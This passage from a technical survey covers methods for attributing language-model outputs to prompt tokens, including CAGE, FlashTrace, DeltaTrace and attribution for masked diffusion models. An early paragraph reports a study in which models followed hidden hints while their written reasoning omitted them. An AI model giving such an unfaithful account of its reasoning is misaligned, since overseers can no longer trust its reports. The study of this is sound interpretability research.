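Changing only the prompt lowers the log-probability by 0.4, the direct effect. Changing only the written text lowers it by 5.9, the indirect effect. Changing both lowers it by 8.9, the total effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 6.3 because the prompt and the text interact, like "capital" and "France" in the earlier example. The two changes account for the total only if the analyst measures the second after making the first. For example, changing the prompt lowers the log-probability by 0.4, and then changing the text lowers it by another 8.5.

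The text a model writes before its answer can pass on the influence of a prompt word without repeating the word. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to multiple-choice questions, always pointing to an answer the model had not chosen. In at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, its written reasoning did not mention the hint. Mediation analysis showed that such reasoning can still carry part of the hint's effect. An analyst therefore can't find this indirect effect by searching the reply for words from the prompt.

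The answer does not always depend on the written text, though. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting with a small Llama model. In the rest, the hint was enough to produce the answer without the reasoning.

### The self-attribution fallacy

An attribution method that gives "Texas" most of the credit for "Austin" has correctly identified which of the earlier tokens made "Austin" likely. A reader who concludes from this that the prompt hardly mattered commits the self-attribution fallacy.

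The fallacy can lead an engineer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a model's summary contains a false statement, and attribution assigns most of the credit to the words just before it in the summary and little to the source document. The engineer may decide that the model made up the statement from its own earlier text, and change how the model generates text. But a misleading passage in the document may have influenced what the model wrote several sentences earlier, which then led to the false statement.

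Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own text takes, using Integrated Gradients on OLMoE and the same 120 short questions as before. When every earlier token could receive credit, it was divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Average share of credit |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt, which gives general instructions | 10% |
| Template tokens, which mark where each message begins and ends | 36% |

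Much of the template share went to the token that marks the start of the text, which attracts attention in almost any input. Without the template tokens, the model's own text gets 45% of the credit and the question 39%, even though these answers had at most 16 tokens. The shares are approximate because Integrated Gradients scores often don't add up correctly on this model.

Long reasoning receives a much larger share of the credit. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several related items scattered through a long text, with and without written reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. When they ranked only the input tokens by credit, the top 10% contained 26% of the true evidence if the model answered directly, but less than 10% if it reasoned first. A random ranking would find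 10% on average, so the attribution was no better than chance when the model reasoned first.

That result comes from a single example, so it only illustrates the problem. Pan and colleagues also describe the attribution method as AttnLRP in the main text but as removing parts of the input in an appendix. Their larger experiments, described below, are better evidence that the problem is common.

### Four remedies

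Researchers have dealt with the model's own text in four ways, each of which answers a different question about "Dallas":

| Remedy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hold the written text fixed | Once the model had written "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is", how much did "Dallas" in the prompt add? |
| Trace credit back through the text | How much of the credit for "Austin" leads back to "Dallas", directly or by way of "Texas"? |
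| Score the reasoning and the answer together | How much did "Dallas" support the whole reply, word for word? |
| Change the prompt and generate anew | What would the model have replied to a prompt without "Dallas"? |

### Holding the written text fixed

Nguyen compared two versions of Integrated Gradients. One held the written text fixed by keeping it in the reference input, and the other let all earlier tokens receive credit. The two rankings of prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 0.56. Holding the text fixed changed the ranking about as much as switching from the logit to the probability does.

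With Integrated Gradients, the ranking of prompt words depends on whether the model's own written words are also scored, because the method averages over a path. If the written text varies too, "Texas" is only half present halfway along the path, and "Dallas" may matter more there than when "Texas" is fully visible. Deleting the scores for the model's own words afterwards does not undo this. Leave-one-out avoids the problem because it changes one prompt word at a time and keeps the rest of the text, whether or not the model's words are scored.

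Holding the model's earlier text fixed measures only the prompt's direct effect on the answer. If the model has already written "Texas", and that makes "Austin" almost certain, "Dallas" in the prompt will get a score near zero. This score means only that the prompt added little after the model had written "Texas".

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to every part of a reply. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the reply into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, keeps the rest and recalculates the average log-probability per token of each later unit. One run of the model measures how removing a sentence affects all later sentences, so a 10-sentence prompt and a 40-sentence reply need only 50 runs besides the original. A linear model then turns the results into a table of how strongly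 each unit affects each later one.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five collections of problems. Its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of an earlier masking method. On school mathematics, the improvement reached 15% to 30%, depending on the model. But when AttriCoT removes a sentence, it leaves the later ones in place, so removing a fact from the question may barely change the answer if the reply repeats that fact. The table shows the individual links in the chain, and the analyst still has to combine them.

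### Tracing credit back with CAGE

CAGE, the method by Walker and Ewetz, combines the links. It starts with any ordinary attribution method and applies it to each generated token, giving credit to all earlier tokens. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total, so that the credit for each token adds up to 1. With $T_{ij}$ for the original score of token $j$ in explaining token $i$:

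$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

The following example uses invented weights and ignores every token except "capital" and "Dallas" in the prompt and "Texas" and "Austin" in the reply:

| Generated token | From "capital" | From "Dallas" | From "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Austin | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the analyst simply discards the credit for "Texas", "capital" is three times as important as "Dallas" for the answer. CAGE instead passes the 0.6 back to the words that led to "Texas", in the same proportions:

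- "Dallas" gets $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$.
- "capital" gets $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$.

"Dallas" now comes first, and the two scores again add up to 1.

A longer reply contains many such chains, some of which pass through several written tokens. CAGE adds them all up with one matrix formula:

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and the rows of $A$ for prompt tokens contain only zeros. $A$ holds the direct credit, $A^2$ the credit that passes through one written token, $A^3$ the credit that passes through two, and so on. In the example, the entry of $A^2$ for "Austin" and "Dallas" is 0.48, and all higher powers are zero. The sum always ends because a token can only draw on earlier tokens. To explain a phrase, the analyst adds the rows of $Y$ for its tokens and reads the prompt columns. Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single row, but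 taken literally, it covers only chains with one written token in between.

The calculation assumes that no word has a negative influence. If a prompt word made "Texas" less likely, CAGE would give it zero credit for "Texas" instead of counting it as evidence against. The calculation also assumes that credit flows linearly, which means that whatever explains "Texas" also explains the effect of "Texas" on "Austin", in the same proportions. The second assumption can fail. If the prompt included the instruction "Name the state first", the instruction would get credit for the appearance of "Texas", and CAGE would pass part of that credit on to "Austin", although the instruction has no bearing on which city is the capital.

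Dividing by the total also hides how strong the influence was. Even if all the earlier words together barely affected a generated token, CAGE still distributes a full unit of credit among them. Walker and Ewetz present the method as a simplified model of how influence spreads, not as a description of the network's calculations.

They also tested CAGE without dividing by the total and without removing negative scores. Credit still flowed linearly in every version, so these tests do not cover the second assumption. Without the division, scores grew uncontrollably along long chains, and keeping negative scores as well made them switch sign repeatedly. They compared the versions with a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and records how fast the original output loses probability. Lower results are better. When CAGE was built on removing sentences from Qwen3-8B's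 input, the result was 0.186 for the standard version, 0.212 without the division and 0.214 when they also kept negative scores. When it was built on a mixture of attention and Integrated Gradients, skipping the division gave a slightly better result, 0.346 instead of 0.351. Dividing by the total and removing negative scores therefore help some underlying methods much more than others.

### Where CAGE gains and loses

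Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the direct credit of each prompt sentence. They used five underlying methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematical word problems and counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share.

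| Underlying method, model | Covered with direct credit only | Covered with CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent, Qwen3-4B | 20% | 46% |
| Sentence removal, Qwen3-4B | 19% | 44% |
| Integrated Gradients, Llama 3 3B | 55% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients, Llama 3 8B | 16% | 15% |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients, Qwen3-8B | 41% | 40% |

CAGE did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three losses were small and all involved Integrated Gradients. The measure favours even distributions, but a model may not rely equally on every relevant sentence. The deletion tests do not have this weakness. CAGE did better in all 120 of them, with average improvements of 11% to 16%, depending on the task and models.

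An example from Walker and Ewetz shows how hard it can be to interpret a traced score. A model had to list three of five facts from its prompt, and they used CAGE to explain its second and third choices. CAGE credited those two facts but also the one the model had listed first. They conclude that the model keeps track of what it has listed to avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but CAGE would also credit the first fact if the later lines had merely copied the format of the first line.

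CAGE also takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate attribution for each generated token. Grouping tokens into sentences keeps the attribution tables small, but a gradient method still has to score every token before averaging the scores within each sentence.

### Faster tracing with FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace to trace credit through long reasoning. It adds up the vectors of all the tokens in a passage and explains the sum, rather than explaining each token separately. The method builds on the information flow routes of Ferrando and Voita, which measure how close each vector in a sum is to the total.

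The saving comes from the way attention works. What source token $j$ contributes to target token $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$, and this vector is the same for all targets. For a passage $S$, the weights can therefore be added first:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

If the weights on "Dallas" are 0.3 for one answer token and 0.1 for another, and the vector for "Dallas" is $(2, 1)$, the combined contribution is $(0.3 + 0.1) \times (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)$. Because the weights are added first, the program handles the long vector once per source token, however long the answer is.

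The recursion works as follows:

1. Explain the final answer, giving credit to both the prompt and the reasoning.
2. Explain the reasoning tokens together, each weighted by the credit it has just received.
3. Multiply the resulting prompt scores by the share of credit that went to the reasoning, and add them to the prompt scores from the first pass.

With $w^{(k)}$ for the prompt scores from pass $k$, where the first pass is number 0, and $\rho_j$ for the share that went to reasoning tokens in pass $j$, the final score after $K$ repetitions is

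$$w = w^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \rho_j \Big)\, w^{(k)}$$

In the Dallas example, the first pass gives "Texas" 0.6 of the credit. The second pass divides this share between "Dallas" and "capital", and the final scores are 0.58 and 0.42, as with CAGE. The methods can differ on longer replies because FlashTrace stops after a fixed number of passes. Pan and colleagues used one repetition in their experiments. If the second pass had left half of the 0.6 on other reasoning tokens, 0.3 of the total credit would never have reached the prompt.

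Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise this limit in *Tracing the Evidence*. They study models that reason about images, and their method adds up every chain. Its formula is almost the same as CAGE's, with an extra factor that can give longer chains less weight. In one example, the crucial evidence was a police officer's cap. Among 176 patches of the image, a patch showing the cap ranked 164th by direct credit, 51st when they followed only the strongest chain and 2nd when they counted all chains. This is one selected case, and the rank of 51st is not a FlashTrace result, but the example shows how evidence can reach an answer through many weak links.

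On text, the evidence for recursion is weaker than Pan and colleagues suggest. They write that even one repetition makes the scores more accurate. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, their deletion result (lower is better) was 0.127 with no repetition, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. A related measure that also checks the size of the scores improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one repetition. Repetition did move credit from the reasoning to the prompt, but it seems to have hardly changed which prompt words ranked highest. FlashTrace's advantage on this task therefore probably comes from explaining whole passages.

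For a 5,000-token reply, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while information flow routes applied token by token took more than 38 minutes. On MoreHopQA, a full token-by-token trace gave slightly better results than FlashTrace, 0.116 against 0.128 (lower is better), but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. FlashTrace needs access to the network's internals and a lot of memory. It used 35 GiB for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens. Recalculating the attention weights as needed reduced this to 13 GiB but took 42% longer.

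FlashTrace's design also has some weaknesses. Pan and colleagues report that when many tokens each supply a little of the evidence, each gets little credit, and important tokens can drop out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can get more credit than their meaning justifies. Vectors that point in opposite directions could also cancel out in the sum, though Pan and colleagues didn't find that this harmed their results.

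The accuracy results depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In a task called variable tracking, a long text contains statements such as "X2 = X1", and the model has to follow a chain of them. Pan and colleagues and a later team, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, both measured how much of the chain was in the top 10% of tokens for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Information flow routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
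|---|---|---|---|
| Three short chains, Pan and colleagues | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Three short chains, Liang and colleagues | 81% | 83% | 72% |
| One longer chain, Pan and colleagues | 25% | 23% | 76% |
| One longer chain, Liang and colleagues | 70% | 71% | 68% |

FlashTrace scored about the same in both tests, but the older methods went from far behind it to slightly ahead. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the body of the text, whereas in the earlier test the question and instructions could probably rank near the top too. The older methods may therefore have found the right statements in that test but ranked them below words from the question. Liang and colleagues also used three repetitions for FlashTrace.

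FlashTrace did not lead on every task, even in Pan and colleagues' own tests. When the model had to find two values for one key, information flow routes recovered 57.5% of the evidence and FlashTrace recovered 55.6%. With eight separate keys to find, FlashTrace and AttnLRP both recovered less than 8%. On the measure that also checks the size of the scores, information flow routes did better than FlashTrace on 6 of the 11 retrieval tasks.

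### Scoring the reasoning and the answer together

DeltaTrace avoids tracing by explaining the whole reply, including the reasoning, rather than only the final answer. Liang and colleagues keep the reply fixed and add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens. They then replace the prompt words under study with end-of-sequence tokens, recalculate the sum, and divide the difference among those words.

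The Dallas example shows why this helps. With invented numbers:

| Part of the reply | Log-probability, full prompt | With "Dallas" masked in the prompt | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | −0.30 | −5.30 | 5.00 |
| is in | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Texas | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| , so the capital is | −0.90 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Austin. | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Whole reply | −1.50 | −6.75 | 5.25 |

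If the analyst explains only the answer, "Austin.", the word "Dallas" in the prompt scores 0.05, because the earlier part of the reply already contains everything the model needs to produce the answer. If the analyst explains the whole reply, "Dallas" scores 5.25, because that score includes the point at which the information entered the text.

The drawback is that each word's score covers the whole reply, so an analyst who cares only about the city cannot tell how much of the score concerns it. In the same table, nearly all of the 5.25 comes from the model repeating the name "Dallas", and hardly any from naming the right capital. A prompt word that affected only the style of the reasoning could also get a high score.

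DeltaTrace divides the difference with secant slopes. An ordinary gradient is the slope of a curve at one point, the tangent. A secant is a straight line between two points on the curve, here the values from the run with the masked prompt and the run with the real one:

$$\text{secant slope} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

In the earlier example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. The secant from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ has a slope of 0.5, and multiplying that slope by the distance of 2 gives the full rise of 1.

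For a product such as $ab$, both factors change at once, and DeltaTrace uses the average of the two runs for each:

$$\Delta(ab) = \bar{b}\,\Delta a + \bar{a}\,\Delta b$$

If both go from 0 to 1, each gets one half. DeltaTrace applies rules of this kind to every operation in the network, from the output back to the embeddings. A word's score is the final slope times the change in its embedding, summed over all dimensions. Because each rule accounts for the exact change, the scores satisfy completeness without the many steps that Integrated Gradients needs. A negative score means that masking the word would have made the reply more likely. The analyst can add up the scores of the words in a sentence to score the sentence.

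More than one division can satisfy completeness. As with AttnLRP, the scores for a product of three or more numbers depend on the order in which the program multiplies them.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that came with FlashTrace. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on six of the 13 tasks. Lower scores are better for the deletion test and higher scores for recovery. For HotpotQA, recovery is the percentage of examples in which the method found all the supporting facts.

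| Task | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace | Recovery, FlashTrace | Recovery, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75% | 85% |
| Finding two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Finding four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Finding eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion result of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. It did not have the best result on the three tasks that require several keys, although it found more of the marked evidence there than FlashTrace did. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of the 48 examples, one more example than DeltaTrace. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a form of recurrent memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 deletion tests.

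The deletion test masks words with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses, and it re-scores the full reply, which is also what DeltaTrace explains. FlashTrace starts from the final answer instead. Some of DeltaTrace's lead therefore comes from its closer match to the test. The recovery results are more independent because they compare the scores with evidence marked in advance.

DeltaTrace uses about as much time and memory as FlashTrace. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and used 18.8 GB of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used 21.5 GB. But DeltaTrace needs a suitable rule for every type of operation, so a new network design may require deriving new rules.

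### Changing the prompt and generating anew

The first three remedies keep the original reply. Letting the model write a new one measures the total effect, because the reasoning can change along with the answer.

Regenerating the reply can give the opposite result from re-scoring the original. If "Houston" replaces "Dallas" in the prompt, the model will probably write "Houston is in Texas, so the capital is Austin." The answer is the same, so using "Dallas" rather than "Houston" made no difference to it. Re-scoring the original reply would still give "Dallas" a high score, because a reply that begins with "Dallas" is very unlikely after a question about Houston. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", both methods show a large effect, since the new reply would name Sacramento.

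Generating a new response suits a safety researcher who wants to know whether removing a sentence from the prompt would have prevented a harmful reply. However, Wei and colleagues point out that this takes much more compute than re-scoring when the reasoning is long.

The reasoning can also vary a lot from one reply to the next. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 replies for each question with a hint. Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint in at least one of 16 replies, but a much lower chance in a single reply. Generating more replies made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

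Measuring the effect of a sentence can take many replies. Suppose that 90 of 100 replies to the full prompt end in "Austin", and 80 of 100 do when one sentence is removed. The difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, so it could be partly or wholly due to chance. Testing each sentence of a 20-sentence prompt this way takes 2,100 complete replies, each with its own reasoning.

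## Attributing a diffusion model's final answer to its prompt

A masked diffusion model passes through intermediate states even when its answer has only five tokens. In an earlier example, the model filled in "the" and the full stop first, then "city" and "of", and "Paris" last. To measure how much "France" and "capital" contributed, an analyst first needs the probability that the model produces "the city of Paris." from the prompt.

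For an autoregressive model, that probability has one formula, because the model always writes from left to right. A diffusion model could have filled in the same five tokens in 541 orders, including orders that fill several positions at once, and different orders can give different probabilities.

### Scoring the answer along its own filling order

The prompt-to-output score introduced earlier uses the order in which the model filled in the answer's tokens. The analyst records this order and adds up the log-probabilities each token had just before the model filled it in. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) proves that this sum is the exact log-probability of the answer if a fixed rule decides which positions come next, such as "fill the position where the model is most confident". With such a rule, only one order can lead to a given answer. If the program picks positions at random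 or can mask a token again, several orders can lead to the same answer, and the sum covers only one of them.

To score a prompt word, the analyst removes it and calculates the sum again for the same answer. With invented numbers:

| Step | Tokens filled in | Full prompt | Without "France" | Without "capital" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, full stop | −2.81 | −2.81 | −2.81 |
| 2 | city, of | −1.27 | −1.97 | −3.36 |
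| 3 | Paris | −0.05 | −3.91 | −0.11 |
| Sum | | −4.13 | −8.69 | −6.28 |

"France" scores 4.56 nats, mostly from the step that filled in "Paris", and "capital" scores 2.15 nats, mostly from the step that filled in "city".

The rule that chooses the order in which tokens are revealed depends on the model's confidence, so it might have chosen a different order without "France" in the prompt. For an altered prompt, the analyst can keep the recorded order, as in the table, or let the rule choose again while still revealing the original tokens. The second option gives the exact probability of the answer under the altered prompt, but it also credits "France" for its effect on the order. Nguyen takes the first option, in which the analyst replays the order the model chose during generation.

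### Averaging over orders and the training bound

Other definitions of the answer's probability don't depend on the recorded order. A two-token answer, "Paris.", is enough to compare them. Suppose the model fills one position at a time:

| Method | Probability, full prompt | Probability, without "France" | Score for "France" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" first | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 | 3.69 |
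| Full stop first | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012 | 3.40 |
| Average the probabilities, then take the logarithm | 0.54 | 0.015 | 3.58 |
| Take the logarithms, then average them | – | – | 3.55 |

In practice, the two orders give different probabilities because nothing in the network guarantees that the model's predictions are consistent with each other.

The third row treats every order as equally likely. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the probability of a response this way. Calculating it exactly is rarely practical, since even ten tokens can be generated one at a time in more than 3.6 million orders.

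The last row corresponds to the evidence lower bound, which developers use to train these models. It is a lower bound because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. With the full prompt, the former is −0.68 and the latter is −0.62. Nie and colleagues estimate the bound for LLaDA by masking a random number of answer tokens and leaving the prompt intact. They add up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens, scale the sum up to the length of the whole answer, and average over many random maskings.

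*LLaDA 1.5* and *DUEL* differ on how much the bound distorts the result. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) calls the error negligible for a well-trained model. In *DUEL*, Turok and colleagues had LLaDA-8B answer six sets of multiple-choice questions by picking the likeliest option. Its average accuracy was 54.3% with the bound. With the exact probability, it was 56.8% when the model filled in its most confident position first and 58.5% when it worked from left to right. The largest gain on a single set was 9.7 percentage points. Both claims could be true, because *LLaDA 1.5* compares the bound with the exact probability for the same process, while *DUEL* also changes the filling order.

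These results concern accuracy, not attribution, but they show that the choice of order can change which answer looks most likely. The bound is poorly suited to explaining a particular run because it describes a model that fills in positions at random. An attribution score is also the difference between two sums, and when both are lower bounds, their difference is not guaranteed to be one and can be too high or too low.

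### Replaying the whole run

An autoregressive model can re-score a finished answer, computing every token's probability in one pass, because each prediction uses only the tokens to its left. A diffusion model uses the tokens on both sides, so if it were given the whole answer, its input would include "Paris" while it was predicting "Paris". Re-scoring therefore requires running the network on each intermediate state, with the original tokens filled in step by step.

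For the five-token prompt and the three-step run, leave-one-out needs 18 passes instead of six. The number of passes grows quickly for longer answers. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B fills in one position per pass in its standard benchmark setting, so a 200-token reply would take 200 passes for every altered prompt.

In *d2*, Wang, Turok and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to calculate the same sum with less computation, for use in reinforcement learning. One method places a fully masked copy of the finished answer next to the original and restricts attention so that each masked position attends only to the tokens filled in before it. A single pass then gives all the probabilities. This works for models that generate text under the same restrictions, but LLaDA doesn't generate text that way. On school mathematics problems, the method gave LLaDA-8B's own answers an average log-probability of −3.051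 per token (a typical probability of about 5%), when the true value was −0.128 (about 88%).

Their other method divides the run into segments and uses one pass for each. It introduces error because it scores tokens filled in late in a segment without the tokens filled in just before them. In the France example, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.55 after step 1 and 0.95 after step 2. If the analyst merged steps 2 and 3 into one segment, the method would give "Paris" a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.95. Using more segments reduces this error but requires more passes.

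### The mask as a reference input

Gradient methods also need a reference input. For masked diffusion models, the mask token is a natural choice because they are trained to treat it as missing information.

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs presented in August 2026, uses the mask in this way. Madsen and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients with the mask's embedding as the reference, so the score for "France" measures the effect of giving the model that specific word rather than only indicating that a word is there.

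Instruction training can mask only the response, as LLaDA's did, so a diffusion model may not learn what a mask in the prompt means. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to predict only the final response, but they masked tokens everywhere, including in the user's message, so that the training data would include masked prompts.

Training replaces whole tokens with the mask, so the model's training inputs include the mask and "France" but never a vector halfway between them. Madsen and colleagues argue that the whole path from the mask to the real token stays within what the model learned, but this is clearly true only of its two ends.

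Some combinations of masks are also rare in training. For example, the analyst might mask the whole France prompt but leave "the", "city", "of" and the full stop visible. If the masking rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as it was in Steerling's fine-tuning, this pattern would occur about once in 1,260 examples. The equivalent pattern for a 100-token prompt would almost never occur. The mask is still a better reference than a vector of zeros, even though some altered prompts would rarely or never appear in training.

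### Do the scores add up?

Nguyen measured the completeness residual, the part of the total that Integrated Gradients scores miss, for the base version of Steerling-8B and for the instruct version, which had learned to follow instructions.

| Integration steps | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 128% |
| 8 | 88% | 72% |
| 32 | 47% | 74% |
| 128 | 26% | 27% |
| 256 | 18% | 21% |
| 512 | – | 24% |
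| 1,024 | – | 15% |
| 2,048 | – | 13% |

The base model's residual fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256. The instruct model's residual fell to 13% at 2,048 steps, with small increases at 32 and 512. It was still falling, so more steps might reduce it further, but explaining the five tokens of "the city of Paris." separately with 2,048 steps each would already take 10,240 forward and backward passes.

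For these tests, Nguyen used a vector of zeros as the reference instead of the mask, which Madsen and colleagues recommend. The figures therefore don't show how well scores add up when the mask is the reference.

More steps did not reliably help on OLMoE, but this does not show that Integrated Gradients works better on diffusion models in general. The two models differ in other ways, and OLMoE's main problem was the sudden switch between experts, which has nothing to do with writing from left to right. An autoregressive model without experts has no such switches, so its residual would probably shrink with more steps too. Comparing Steerling with a similar model of that kind would be a fairer test of the generation process.

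### Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, introduced a method that shows how the prompt's influence changes during generation. Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. Choose a denoising step $t$ and a layer of the network. The score $F_t$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the committed tokens, which are the answer tokens that have become visible and will not be masked again.
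2. Run the network on the partly filled answer twice, once with the real prompt and once with every prompt token masked. The committed tokens stay in place both times. Record the chosen layer's activations, $a$ with the real prompt and $a'$ with the masked one.
3. Move in a straight line from $a'$ to $a$. At each point, insert the mixed activations into the layer, run the layers above it and compute the gradient of $F_t$.
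4. Average the gradients and multiply them by the difference between the two sets of activations:

$$(a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

5. The symbol $\odot$ means that each number is multiplied by its counterpart. Add up the results at each position to get one score per token.

The analyst repeats the procedure for other layers and steps. Every token then has a whole grid of scores.

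In the France example, the committed tokens after step 2 are "the", "city", "of" and the full stop. The word "capital" might score highly because it supports "city". "France" gets no credit for "Paris" yet, because the model has not filled in that token. Alternatively, the analyst can choose a fixed target, such as the complete answer, and score it at every step.

The scores at all positions should add up to the difference in $F_t$ between the real and the masked prompt. Aswal and Hudelot checked this for 72 combinations of layer and step in one run. With 1,000 points on the path, the error was always below 1%, but their experiments used only 12 points.

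This total includes the answer positions as well as the prompt positions. Masking the prompt changes the activations at "city", so some of the prompt's influence is counted there. The activation at "France" also contains information from the words around it. The scores at the five prompt positions therefore do not fully divide the prompt's influence among its words.

DLIG's default score also differs from the sum along the recorded order because it scores "Paris" once the word is visible, rather than just before the model fills it in, when the position is still masked. The network can then partly rely on the word itself, which may make the prompt seem less important than it was. However, the network does not simply copy the visible answer token; in one check, its top prediction matched that token in 79% of cases.

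### From many scores to one

DLIG explains how the prompt supports the model's commitment at each step. An analyst who wants a single score for "France" still has to choose a layer and decide how to combine the steps. With invented scores from one layer:

| Word | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| "France" | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.53 |

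In one of their illustrations, Aswal and Hudelot average over all 64 denoising steps, which ranks "capital" first, but "France" ranks first if the analyst uses only the last step. Averaging gives more weight to tokens that the model filled in early, because they count again at every later step.

Another option is to score each masked answer token only once, just before it is filled in, and add up the scores. If the analyst also keeps the reference and the filling order fixed, the total is the difference in the answer's log-probability along the recorded order. This would be closer to prompt-to-output attribution, though Aswal and Hudelot did not test it.

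### Three experiments

Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters that its developers adapted from a medium-sized version of GPT-2.

In the first experiment, the model was given 500 pairs of sentences and had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in both. It answered "Yes" too often. It was right for 91% of the pairs with the same meaning but only 36% of those with different meanings. Aswal and Hudelot tested whether "Yes" and "No" answers drew on the prompt in different layers of the network and found that they did not. The average depth, weighted by attribution, was 7.02 for "Yes" and 7.01 for "No" in a network of 24 layers.

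In a hand-picked example about the word "channel", both occurrences received high scores. The word "France" in "between France and England" counted slightly against the correct answer in the earliest layers but supported it in later ones.

This experiment also shows that the default score misses much of the period in which the model may already favour an answer. "Yes" answers had a high probability at the first denoising step, but 93% of the test examples had no attribution at that step because the model had not yet committed to any part of its answer.

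The second experiment used 500 logic puzzles with invented categories. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus", some of them irrelevant, and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The model has to follow a chain of two to five facts. Aswal and Hudelot compared 286 successes with 69 failures in which the model chose the wrong category. They left out 145 replies that named the wrong subject or a category that was not on offer. (Elsewhere they give the three groups as 275, 64 and 161.)

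To find which facts mattered for the choice, Aswal and Hudelot scored the facts separately for the correct answer and the wrong one, then subtracted the second set of scores from the first. The share of positive credit on the correct chain was 15.0 percentage points above chance when the model succeeded and 13.8 points above chance when it failed, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The model had drawn on the right facts even when its answer was wrong, so they conclude that the errors came from how it used those facts.

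The evidence for this conclusion is limited. With only 69 failures, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The excluded replies made up 29% of the total and included some of the model's worst errors, which may well have had other causes. In the failures, the facts the model cited in its reply also scored higher than other facts. Where the cited chain and the correct chain differed, neither scored clearly higher.

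In the third experiment, the model filled in the missing third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. It drew on the text on both sides of the gap, most strongly on the adjacent words. The earlier sentences had slightly more total influence on average (34.2) than the later ones (32.5).

Aswal and Hudelot also report that results were better for stories in which the model relied more on the context, but this link appeared only late in the process. They measured quality by how many words the new sentence shared with the original. The link is weak, and context credit did not differ significantly at any step between the better and worse halves of the stories.

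The result also depended on which sentence the score used as its target. The correlation over all steps was 0.01 with the model's own sentence as the target and 0.20 with the original sentence as a fixed target. With the fixed target, it was about as strong at the beginning as at the end. Aswal and Hudelot suspect that the fixed target inflates the correlation, because in the better stories the model's sentence is closer to the original anyway.

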